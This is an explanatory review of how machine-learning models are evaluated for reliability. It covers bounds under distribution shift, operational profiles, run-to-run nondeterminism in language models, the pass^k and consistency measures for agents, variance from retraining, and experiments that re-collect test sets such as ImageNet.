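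The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. At the new hospital, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their rate at the old hospital by at most the largest gap. At the old hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h at the new hospital is therefore at most the sum of its error at the old hospital, the gap, and λ, which is h*'s total error across the two hospitals. For example, a model with an error of 5 percent at the old hospital, a gap of 8 points and a λ of 4 points has an error of at most 17 percent at the new one.

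A tester can estimate the gap using images from the new hospital without their diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues mix unlabelled inputs from the two sources and train a second classifier to tell them apart. The gap is small if this classifier does no better than chance and largest if it separates the sources perfectly. This estimate can overstate the danger, because a hospital's name in the corner of each image could push the gap to its maximum even if the model under test doesn't use the name. Estimating λ is harder because it depends on correct diagnoses at the new hospital, which the tester doesn't have.

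The full theorem also adds an allowance for error in estimating the gap from a sample. For a simple rule that weighs nine measurements, with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital, the allowance is about 57 points at 95 percent confidence. Cutting it to five points would require about two million patients from each. The bound helps explain what has to stay similar between hospitals, but few hospitals could use it to certify a model.

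#### Models that may decline to answer

Much stronger guarantees are possible for a model that can abstain. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines a reliable learner as one that can guarantee that a single prediction is correct. The method keeps every rule that fits all the training data and answers only where those rules agree.

Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood marker exceeds an unknown threshold. In the training data, every patient with a reading up to 30 is healthy and every patient with 40 or more is ill, so the threshold must lie between 30 and 40. At any hospital, the learner can safely call a patient at 25 healthy and a patient at 45 ill, but it abstains at 35.

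The guarantee holds under any shift in the inputs, provided the true rule is among those the learner considers and stays the same at the new hospital. If most new patients have readings between 30 and 40, the learner will almost never answer. For some simple cases, such as straight-line rules and roughly bell-shaped data, Balcan and colleagues calculate how much of a new population the guarantee still covers.

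### The case for training-like conditions

The bounds under shift are so weak that a team might test only under training-like conditions and make no claims about other conditions. A score of 92 percent on random patients from one hospital, for example, has a definite meaning and a known margin of error. The team could also argue that no model works everywhere. Freiesleben and Grote observe that performance is hardly ever stable under every possible change, so a tester who looks hard enough will find a change that breaks the model. Grote and colleagues describe the case for testing only under training-like conditions without fully endorsing it, and call the theory behind it a theory of an "ideal case".

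A training-like test also lets developers reject bad models with little effort. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared image classifiers' failure rates with those that safety standards allow. In one common standard, the strictest level for equipment that works only on demand allows about one failure in 10,000 uses. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model meets this level takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. The best classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 on photographs like those in their training data. A model that falls this far short on familiar cases can be rejected without testing it under different conditions, such as at a second hospital.

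However, the guarantee behind a test score does not depend on the training data, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any model fixed before the test. Grote and colleagues introduce the guarantee this way, supposing that someone else has proposed the model and the tester draws cases to check it. A random sample of 4,612 patients from a second hospital therefore gives the model's accuracy there to within two points, however much those patients differ from the training patients. A buyer at the second hospital has no mathematical reason to prefer a test at the first.

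Supporters of training-like tests can reply that a team can only draw a random sample from a population it has access to. It can sample patients from the hospital that supplied its data, but it can't sample next year's patients, and it rarely has access to hospitals in general. For a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is also the number of hospitals, not the number of patients. With ten randomly chosen hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 43 points for the average accuracy across all hospitals, though other methods give a narrower margin if accuracy varies little between hospitals. The team therefore has a good reason to limit its claim to the first hospital, but this doesn't justify a buyer elsewhere in treating that hospital's score as a forecast.

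### The case for changed conditions

Lohn starts from the gap between held-out cases and real operation, where systems meet situations unlike those in their training data. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can sometimes hand control to a person, but that is impossible in a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. Somebody therefore needs to know beforehand how well the car drives in unfamiliar conditions.

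Rare conditions can also cause most of the failures. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 decisions in the 90 percent of its driving that is familiar, once in 1,000 in the 9 percent that is somewhat unfamiliar, and once in ten in the 1 percent that is very unfamiliar. The very unfamiliar driving produces about 85 percent of all failures, and a test on familiar roads would miss all of these.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes a philosophical argument for robustness. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but is right by luck, so most philosophers would not call it knowledge. According to Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh argues that a guarantee of accuracy is similarly not enough for knowledge, and that the model must also respond to the right features and predict accurately in situations that could have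 occurred but did not.

Grote and colleagues give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would have scored well on held-out photographs with the same backgrounds but misclassified a husky in the snow. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that relied on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays.

Testers still have to choose among endless possible changes. They can't just increase the amount of change, because its form also matters. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways and found that five image classifiers mostly lost accuracy gradually, but all five did worse with many small patches over a picture than with one large patch of the same total area. The theorems above don't establish how well results under one change predict results under another, but experiments can measure this. Some changes also have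 little to do with ordinary use. Lohn points out that nobody considers cars brittle just because anyone with some knowledge of cars can drain the brake fluid.

Lohn proposes estimating how often and how far inputs will depart from the training data. Certifiers could sort situations into levels, from familiar to very unfamiliar, and set an acceptable failure rate for each level according to how often it will arise. This makes the choice of which changes to test much less arbitrary, but it also alters the purpose of the test, because estimating those frequencies already involves describing the expected conditions of use, including familiar ones.

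### The case for the expected conditions of use

Software engineers call such a description an operational profile. It gives the kinds of input a system will receive in use and the share of each. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. This definition does not depend on whether those tasks resemble the training data.

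If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the tasks and the model fails on it with probability pᵢ, then:

chance of failing on one task: p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

chance of completing n independent tasks without failure: (1 − p)ⁿ

The same model can be much more reliable for one user than for another because their tasks differ. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of coding tasks and 5 percent of legal tasks. For a programmer whose work is 90 percent coding and 10 percent law, it fails on 1.4 percent of tasks overall and has a 49 percent chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure. For a lawyer with the opposite mix, it fails on 4.6 percent of tasks and has a 9 percent chance of completing 50 without a failure.

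Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to rank models, cannot support claims about reliability, because a benchmark's mix of questions may not match any user's mix.

Uncertainty about the failure rate also affects the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure. A user might think it equally likely that a model never fails and that it fails on 2.8 percent of tasks. The average failure rate is 1.4 percent, as for the programmer, but the chance of 50 tasks without a failure is 62 percent instead of 49. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for this uncertainty with Bayesian statistics, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them with test results. People may disagree about the prior, so the method uses a range of priors and produces a range of answers. Results on Python coding can inform the estimate for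 C++, but the method treats distant fields, such as law and coding, separately.

The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. It does not suit an AI agent that works through many connected steps, because a mistake in one step can cause the next to fail. The failures are then not independent, so multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the wrong overall probability.

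#### Averages and worst cases

An operational profile produces an average, which can hide a rare but severe failure. If accuracy drops by 20 points on a scanner that takes 1 percent of the images, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. The definition of robustness by Freiesleben and Grote, on which Tamponi and colleagues build, would catch this. Written as a formula, it requires:

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

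T is what should stay stable, which here is the model's accuracy. M is what changes, which here is the make of scanner, and the domain is the set of makes to consider. The expression do(M) = m means that someone sets the make of scanner to m, d measures how much the accuracy changes, and α is the tolerance. With a tolerance of three points, the model fails because of that one scanner, however rarely the hospital uses it. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a smaller loss of accuracy in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

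A buyer may want both calculations. The average gives the number of errors to expect in a year, and the requirement on every scanner protects patients who are scanned on a bad one.

#### Local and global reliability

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, but this leaves open where the process has to be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* defines local reliability as reaching the truth in scenarios linked to the one at hand, and global reliability as reaching it across all or many uses of a method.

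Grote and colleagues report that the philosopher Buijsman defends a local version, using examples from machine learning. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's answer about a 60-year-old if the model is reliable for similar patients, even if it does badly on infants. The range of similar cases must be large enough that a correct answer is not just luck.

Another account, computational reliabilism, combines evidence from formal checks, benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, records of past use and expert judgement. It therefore counts tests under training-like conditions and tests under changed conditions as partial evidence for the same conclusion. Grote and colleagues object that records of past use and expert judgement are useful only where a field has settled standards for using models. In criminal justice, for example, people still dispute how much a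 judge should rely on an algorithm's risk estimate.

### Choosing the range

For a hospital deciding whether to install a model, a test under the expected conditions of use is best justified, because it estimates what the hospital needs to know and Hoeffding's inequality applies to any population that a tester can sample. But someone has to choose the range of conditions, and that choice can decide the result. For example, a developer could test a model on fifty groups of patients and then announce that it is only for the twelve on which it did well. This is another way of using the test set to make a choice, and the remedy is similar. The developer can either fix the range before looking at the results or confirm it on fresh cases.

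*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that the simplest way of basing the range on similarity fails. This approach requires a trustworthy classification to stay the same for every realistic input within a fixed distance. A handwritten 2 that the model classifies correctly can be altered in tiny steps until it is a clear 3, with every image along the way realistic. The first altered image is within the fixed distance, so the model must still classify it as a 2. The same argument applies to the next image, and so on up to the clear 3. Only a label that the model assigns to every input, or to none, can meet the requirement. Hornischer also derives this result from four more general principles, without assuming such a chain of images.

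The argument rules out only a requirement that the answer never change within a fixed distance of an input. Letting the distance vary from input to input removes the contradiction, but Hornischer considers the resulting requirement too weak and finds a probabilistic definition more promising. The argument does not affect operational profiles, because an average can stay high despite some wrong answers near the border between a 2 and a 3. It also does not affect a version of Buijsman's view that counts the share of correct answers among similar inputs.

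With a profile, the more practical danger is a wrong forecast. If only the forecast shares are wrong, the effect is easy to calculate. In the scanner example, with accuracies of 95 and 60 percent, overall accuracy falls 3.5 points below the prediction for every ten points by which the forecast understates the share of bedside images. If the accuracies were 95 and 93 percent, it would fall only 0.2 points below. A tester can therefore judge from the accuracy gap between groups how much the forecast matters, and can repeat the calculation with several plausible mixes.

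Releasing a model can change the data it is used on, making the developers' forecast of that data wrong. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model to help decide whom to treat first. Patients who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the model is used on a different group than its developers expected. Retraining on the new group may change the group again. In theory, the process can settle at a point where the model's predictions no longer change the data, but only under very demanding conditions.

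Medicine is a precedent for working without a complete theory of when something will succeed. Doctors often do not know how a drug works, but trials can still show that it does. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) compares the evaluation of machine-learning systems with the process that gathers the information doctors need to use a substance as a treatment. A hospital could take this approach with the pneumonia model and widen the range of uses as evidence came in. It might begin with adults on its main scanner, add the bedside machine after a separate trial, and treat children as a new use that needs its own test.

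## Experiments that repeat the same test

Testers can start measuring how consistent a model is by repeating the same test. They can give one trained model the same input again, or train another model by the same procedure and score it on the same test. Either experiment shows how much results vary when nothing is deliberately changed, and therefore how large a drop in performance under new conditions, such as at a different hospital, would have to be to suggest a real difference.

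### Why one prompt can give different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score yᵢ for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. With two possible tokens scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 percent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 98 percent chance at 0.25. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. This turns off random sampling, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different text each time.

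Language models often give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models from 2023 and 2024 the same multiple-choice questions from eight tasks ten times at temperature 0. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between its best and worst runs. Of 100 college mathematics questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 44 correctly in all ten runs, another 44 in only some runs, and 12 in none. Its text varied across the ten runs on every question.

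Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70 percent between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best possible score counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the worst possible score counts it only if every run did. For GPT-4o on the mathematics questions, these scores are 88 and 44 percent, though no actual run scored either.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order varies mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), rather than because parts of a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times, as many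 programmers had assumed.

A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the chip may divide up the same sum differently, which may change the last digits of a token's score. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

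Experiments support this account. When Atil and colleagues ran one of their models on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding it up, its answers stopped varying. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, this reduced the number of different completions for one prompt at temperature 0 from 80 to one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the new calculations added about 61.5 percent in computing overhead, which another team later cut to about 34 percent.

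Storing numbers with more digits also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit numbers largely remove the errors that appear with 16-bit formats. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across chips, batch sizes and models, and found that they varied negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers contain more tokens in this middle range, which may be why Atil and colleagues found longer answers less stable.

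*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) uses "run-to-run nondeterminism" only for differences that arise when even the batch stays the same, and treats the effect of a changing batch separately. The metrologists' rule that "the same conditions" must come with a list applies here, because two identical prompts sent to the same model on a public service arrive among different requests from other users, which can change the batch.

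These small differences matter more for an agent, because each step of its work builds on the one before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents in 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. They ran each combination ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Within a single combination, the highest and lowest scores of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs each of two agents once and finds a gap of two or three points may therefore be seeing only random variation.

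Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier, and it could lower them. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at 0, with the same spread between runs. Many newer models don't let users set the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0 where possible, but could not do so for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Repeated runs of these models vary because of both random sampling and the server.

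### Counting repeated successes

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success across repeated executions of a task. Its main measure, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service work. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i and there are N tasks, then:

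pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

Pass@k, which looks similar to pass^k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep one that works. Pass^k is more useful to a customer whose refund is handled once by an agent, with nobody checking.

Two agents can have the same average success rate and very different values of pass^k. Suppose both succeed in 80 percent of attempts. If the first succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the second always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, its pass^4 is 0.80. The second agent's owner can find the tasks it always fails and send those requests to a person, but the first agent's customers can't tell which requests will go wrong.

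*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that a task's pass^k equals its single-attempt success rate to the power k only if the attempts are independent. The example also shows that, even with independent attempts, raising the average success rate across tasks to the power k underestimates the average pass^k unless all the tasks are equally hard for the agent.

A tester never knows pᵢ exactly. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the usual estimate of the chance that k attempts all succeed is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, which gives 0.54. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, uses this estimate and states that the attempts must be independent and made under one fixed configuration. Heavy server traffic that spoils several attempts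 together would break the independence assumption.

Recent benchmarks apply the measure to some of the strongest current models. *ShellBench* (2026) gives models three attempts at each everyday computer task, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives them eight attempts at each auditing task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The last column of the table below shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard.

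| Benchmark and model | k | Average success | Success on all k attempts | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 63.0% | 44.7% | 25% |
| *ShellBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 56.6% | 42.3% | 18% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
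| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |

All of these models are far steadier than the last column would suggest, because much of their success comes from tasks they complete every time. Their success rates still fall considerably between one attempt and many, some more than others. On the auditing tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 is three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a single attempt and 13 points behind over eight attempts. On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success and second for success in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89 percent of those tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11 percent of them every time.

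Some of this variation comes from outside the models. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, another language model played the customer, and its wording differed from one attempt to the next. They say their figures therefore measure robustness to a range of conversations rather than repetition of one fixed dialogue. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra's success also varied with its effort setting, rising from 50.0 percent at the lowest to 63.3 percent at the highest, so attempts at different settings would not be repeats of the same test.

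When a benchmark has few tasks, pass^k changes in large steps. *Bank-World* has 25 tasks, so each one accounts for four percentage points of pass^8. In one of its settings, a Gemini model had mixed results on 19 tasks, failed the other six every time, and scored a pass^8 of zero. One more success on a task that it had completed seven times out of eight would have raised its score to 4 percent.

### Outcome consistency and the number of runs

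An agent that always fails at a task is also consistent, in a sense that pass^k ignores. Rabanser and colleagues, who found only modest consistency in the 15 models they tested, measure it with a formula that treats steady success and steady failure alike:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is again the success rate on a task. The squared term is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to 0 when p is one half, where the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Outcome consistency is 0.6², or 0.36, for the agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task, and 1.00 for the agent that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth.

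Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4(p − p²), anyone with a table of pass^k values can work out outcome consistency from the first two:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass^1 of 0.69 and a pass^2 of 0.60, which gives a consistency of about 0.64. GPT-6 Astra, with 0.44 and 0.29, has a consistency of about 0.40. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest pass rates of the three, 0.28 and 0.22, but the highest consistency, about 0.76. It failed all eight attempts on 56 percent of the tasks, and the formula counts those tasks as fully consistent.

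The measured value is too high when there are few runs. Suppose a tester runs each task twice with the agent whose true consistency is 0.36. Both attempts succeed 64 percent of the time and both fail 4 percent of the time, so they agree on 68 percent of tasks. Each agreement looks like a success rate of 0 or 1 and scores 1, while each disagreement looks like a rate of one half and scores 0. The tester will therefore measure 0.68 on average. For K independent runs, the expected result is:

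expected reading = C + (1 − C) / K

where C is the true consistency. With five runs, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, a true 0.36 reads 0.49 on average, and an agent whose every result is a coin toss reads 0.20 instead of zero. With a single run per task every agent reads 1.00. The bias does not reverse the expected order of two agents with the same number of runs, but five runs shrink the gap between them by a fifth. It can easily mislead someone who compares a two-run figure from one paper with a ten-run figure from another.

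Rearranging the formula removes the bias:

C = (K × reading − 1) / (K − 1)

The correction brings a value of 0.49 from five runs back to 0.36. The version that uses pass^1 and pass^2 needs no correction, because the usual estimate of pass^k already accounts for the number of attempts. Neither method makes up for a shortage of data, and with few tasks the corrected value can fall below zero.

### Training the model again

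All the experiments so far repeat the same input on the same model. To measure how much results vary when a model is retrained, researchers usually change the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, note that minor variations in training can change which of two methods performs better. They list Bouthillier and colleagues' *Accounting for variance in machine learning benchmarks* (2021) among earlier efforts to include such variation in statistical tests.

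Hagmann and colleagues' own example is a method for fine-tuning, or further training, a language model called BART to summarise news articles. The method's inventors had reported the best of ten training runs. Hagmann's team trained the model 30 times, combining three values of a setting called λ, two kinds of random noise and five random seeds. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The best version of the new method scored 44.72 on one form of ROUGE, against 44.15 for the best ordinary BART model, but the new method's average across all 30 versions was 41.06.

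To find out which choice was responsible, Hagmann and colleagues split the variance in the scores into components. They treat each score as an overall average plus a deviation for the article, a deviation for each training choice, and a remainder. If these parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

total variance = variance between articles + variance from λ + variance from the seed + variance from the noise type + remainder

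Across three forms of ROUGE, differences between articles accounted for 48 to 63 percent of the variance in scores, because some articles are easier to summarise than others. The strength of λ accounted for 8 to 28 percent, and the random seed for less than 1 percent. Changing λ alters the recipe, so by a strict definition this study found very little retraining variation and a large effect from a choice the developer controls.

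The tiny figure for the seed measures only its effect on the average. If one seed produces better summaries of sports reports but worse summaries of political reports, the gains and losses cancel in the average, and the difference is counted in the remainder, which was 23 to 28 percent here. Retraining can therefore produce two models with equal scores but different errors, like the two pneumonia models.

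In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) compares two simple models that estimated air temperature from a pollution monitor's real readings. Both used humidity, and each also used sensors that the other did not. They had similar average errors and reacted similarly to added noise, so they would have looked interchangeable in a standard evaluation. But the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, which random error would not cause. Žliobaitė argues that models with this problem may predict well but do not yet measure a well-defined quantity.

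The example shows why a researcher who retrains a model should compare the individual outputs as well as the scores. It doesn't show how often a change of seed alone produces such a pattern, because the models had different inputs and Žliobaitė tested them on data from a later period than their training data.

### The intraclass correlation

The variance components also give a single figure, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

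intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + all other variance)

This has the same form as the reliability coefficient of classical test theory, with articles in place of students. In the summarising study it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.48 for the three forms of ROUGE. Hagmann and colleagues describe the first two as moderate and the last as poor, following a guideline that calls values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. They mention that another author uses a single threshold of 0.80.

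*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) uses a different scale for a related coefficient, on which 0.63 would be "questionable", 0.56 "poor" and 0.48 "unacceptable". There is no mathematical reason to prefer either scale. How much noise is tolerable depends on what the scores are used for. A coefficient that is high enough for comparing two research methods may be too low for choosing a patient's treatment.

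Another drawback of a fixed threshold is that the coefficient depends on the mix of items, just as the classical one depends on the mix of students. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.81 but an intraclass correlation of 0, because there are no real differences between tasks. If half of the tasks are replaced with hard ones on which it succeeds 5 percent of the time, its outcome consistency stays at 0.81 but its intraclass correlation rises to 0.81, even though the agent is no steadier on any task than before.

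Medical researchers use the intraclass correlation to check whether a patient gets the same prediction twice. Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing effectiveness of image perturbation and test retest imaging*, studied models that predict from breast scans whether a tumour will respond completely to treatment. Seventy-one of their patients had two scans a short time apart. For one ordinary model, the intraclass correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.45, though with so few patients the true value could plausibly be from 0.25 to 0.62.

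They also simulated repeat scans by slightly altering the images and the tumour's outline, much as the earlier head-and-neck cancer study did. Of the 1,120 image measurements, 977 looked at least as repeatable in the simulation as between real scans. The main reason was probably that the outline varied more between real scans than in the simulation. Simulating a repeat test requires guessing how much would ordinarily vary, and their guess was too low.

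Discarding less repeatable measurements helped up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues kept only those with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.90 between real scans, the model's predictions became highly repeatable, and its AUC on new patients rose from 0.56, little better than guessing, to 0.77. When they raised the threshold to 0.95, only five measurements remained, none clearly linked to the outcome, and the AUC fell to 0.59.

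### What repetition leaves out

Repeated runs cannot reveal a constant error. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty asked language models to pick the best of five answers to a question and repeated each request 100 times. At temperature 0, on the researchers' own machines, every judge made the same choice every time and earned a perfect coefficient of 1. In the hardest set, more than half the questions had no correct answer among the five, so on those questions the judges chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". The setting hides the model's uncertainty by always showing the same draw. At a temperature of 0.25, the coefficients were between 0.42 and 0.80.

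If an agent completes a task 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Further runs would narrow the range of possible failure rates, but only for that task.

Repeated runs also add less information about other tasks than their number might suggest. Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts with each model, but on only 507 tasks. If each attempt had been at a separate task, the standard error of Claude Opus 5's average success would have been about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues correctly give it as 1.9 points, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A team with a fixed budget that wants to know how a model does on business tasks in general will usually learn more from new tasks than from a twentieth attempt at the old ones.

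Repeating a test also cannot show how the results would change if a fixed condition were varied. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes consistency across repeated administrations from consistency across different wordings of the same question, and asks researchers who make claims about a model's psychology to test both. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out that a character in a story holds a false belief. The model's accuracy was 97.5 percent when the story put an object in a box and 0 percent when it put the object on the box.

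## Experiments that change the conditions

A hospital choosing a model usually knows how it scores on cases like those in training and wants to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients. The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict this. Experimenters can test the same models on cases like those in training and under changed conditions, then compare the scores. The training-like scores may predict the scores under changed conditions, only the ranking of the models, or neither.

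### A test set collected again

The best-known early experiments used image classifiers that are now long out of date. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They tried to keep everything else the same by drawing new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

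Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. But the ranking hardly changed. That model moved from first place to third, and the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place kept their positions.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it would rarely move a score by more than a point. The newest models lost the least, which suggests that the original scores had not been inflated by years of tuning against the same test sets. If they had been, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

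ImageNet scores therefore ranked classifiers well but overstated how often they would be right on new, similar photographs. The team had copied a published procedure as closely as it could, yet the small differences that remained lowered accuracy by 11 points or more.

### Two ways to score a drop

Researchers summarise such drops with two different figures. The retention ratio is the share of a model's accuracy that survives the change:

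retention ratio = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under original conditions

Effective robustness compares the model with what its original score would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy under changed conditions − accuracy predicted from the original score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many models. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues' line is:

predicted new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

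Four of their models show how the two figures can diverge:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Retention ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.87 | +0.4 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.86 | +0.3 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.83 | −0.3 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.78 | +1.5 points |

AlexNet, the oldest of the four models, ranks last by retention ratio and first by effective robustness. It lost the largest share of its accuracy, but a loss of about that size is expected for a model with such low original accuracy. Its lead in the last column is small relative to the margin of error, which is about one point for each new score. All four models are close to the line, so none is much more robust to the change than its original score would predict.

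A model can lose 11 points and still be exactly on the line, so an effective robustness of zero should not reassure a buyer. The retention ratio doesn't correct for guessing. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random has 50 percent accuracy under any conditions, so it scores a perfect 1.00. A model that falls from 95 percent to 50 scores 0.53, which suggests that it kept about half of its ability, although it now does no better than chance.

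### Scores along a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of change. They included methods much older than deep networks, such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other after stretching both scales:

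Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 98 percent about 2. This spreads out scores near the top of the scale, where each percentage point removes a larger share of a model's errors. Going from 97 to 98 percent removes a third of them, while going from 60 to 61 percent removes only a fortieth.

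On these scales, the models' scores fell close to straight lines. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on Recht and colleagues' new images. It was 0.984 for models trained to classify land use from satellite pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. For photographs of animals from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet and only 0.54 among the others. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more data or adjusting the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

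Such a line is of limited use to a buyer because its slope and height are different for each change of conditions. To draw the line for its own patients, a hospital would have to test several models on X-rays it had already diagnosed, and it could use those same X-rays to directly test the model it wanted.

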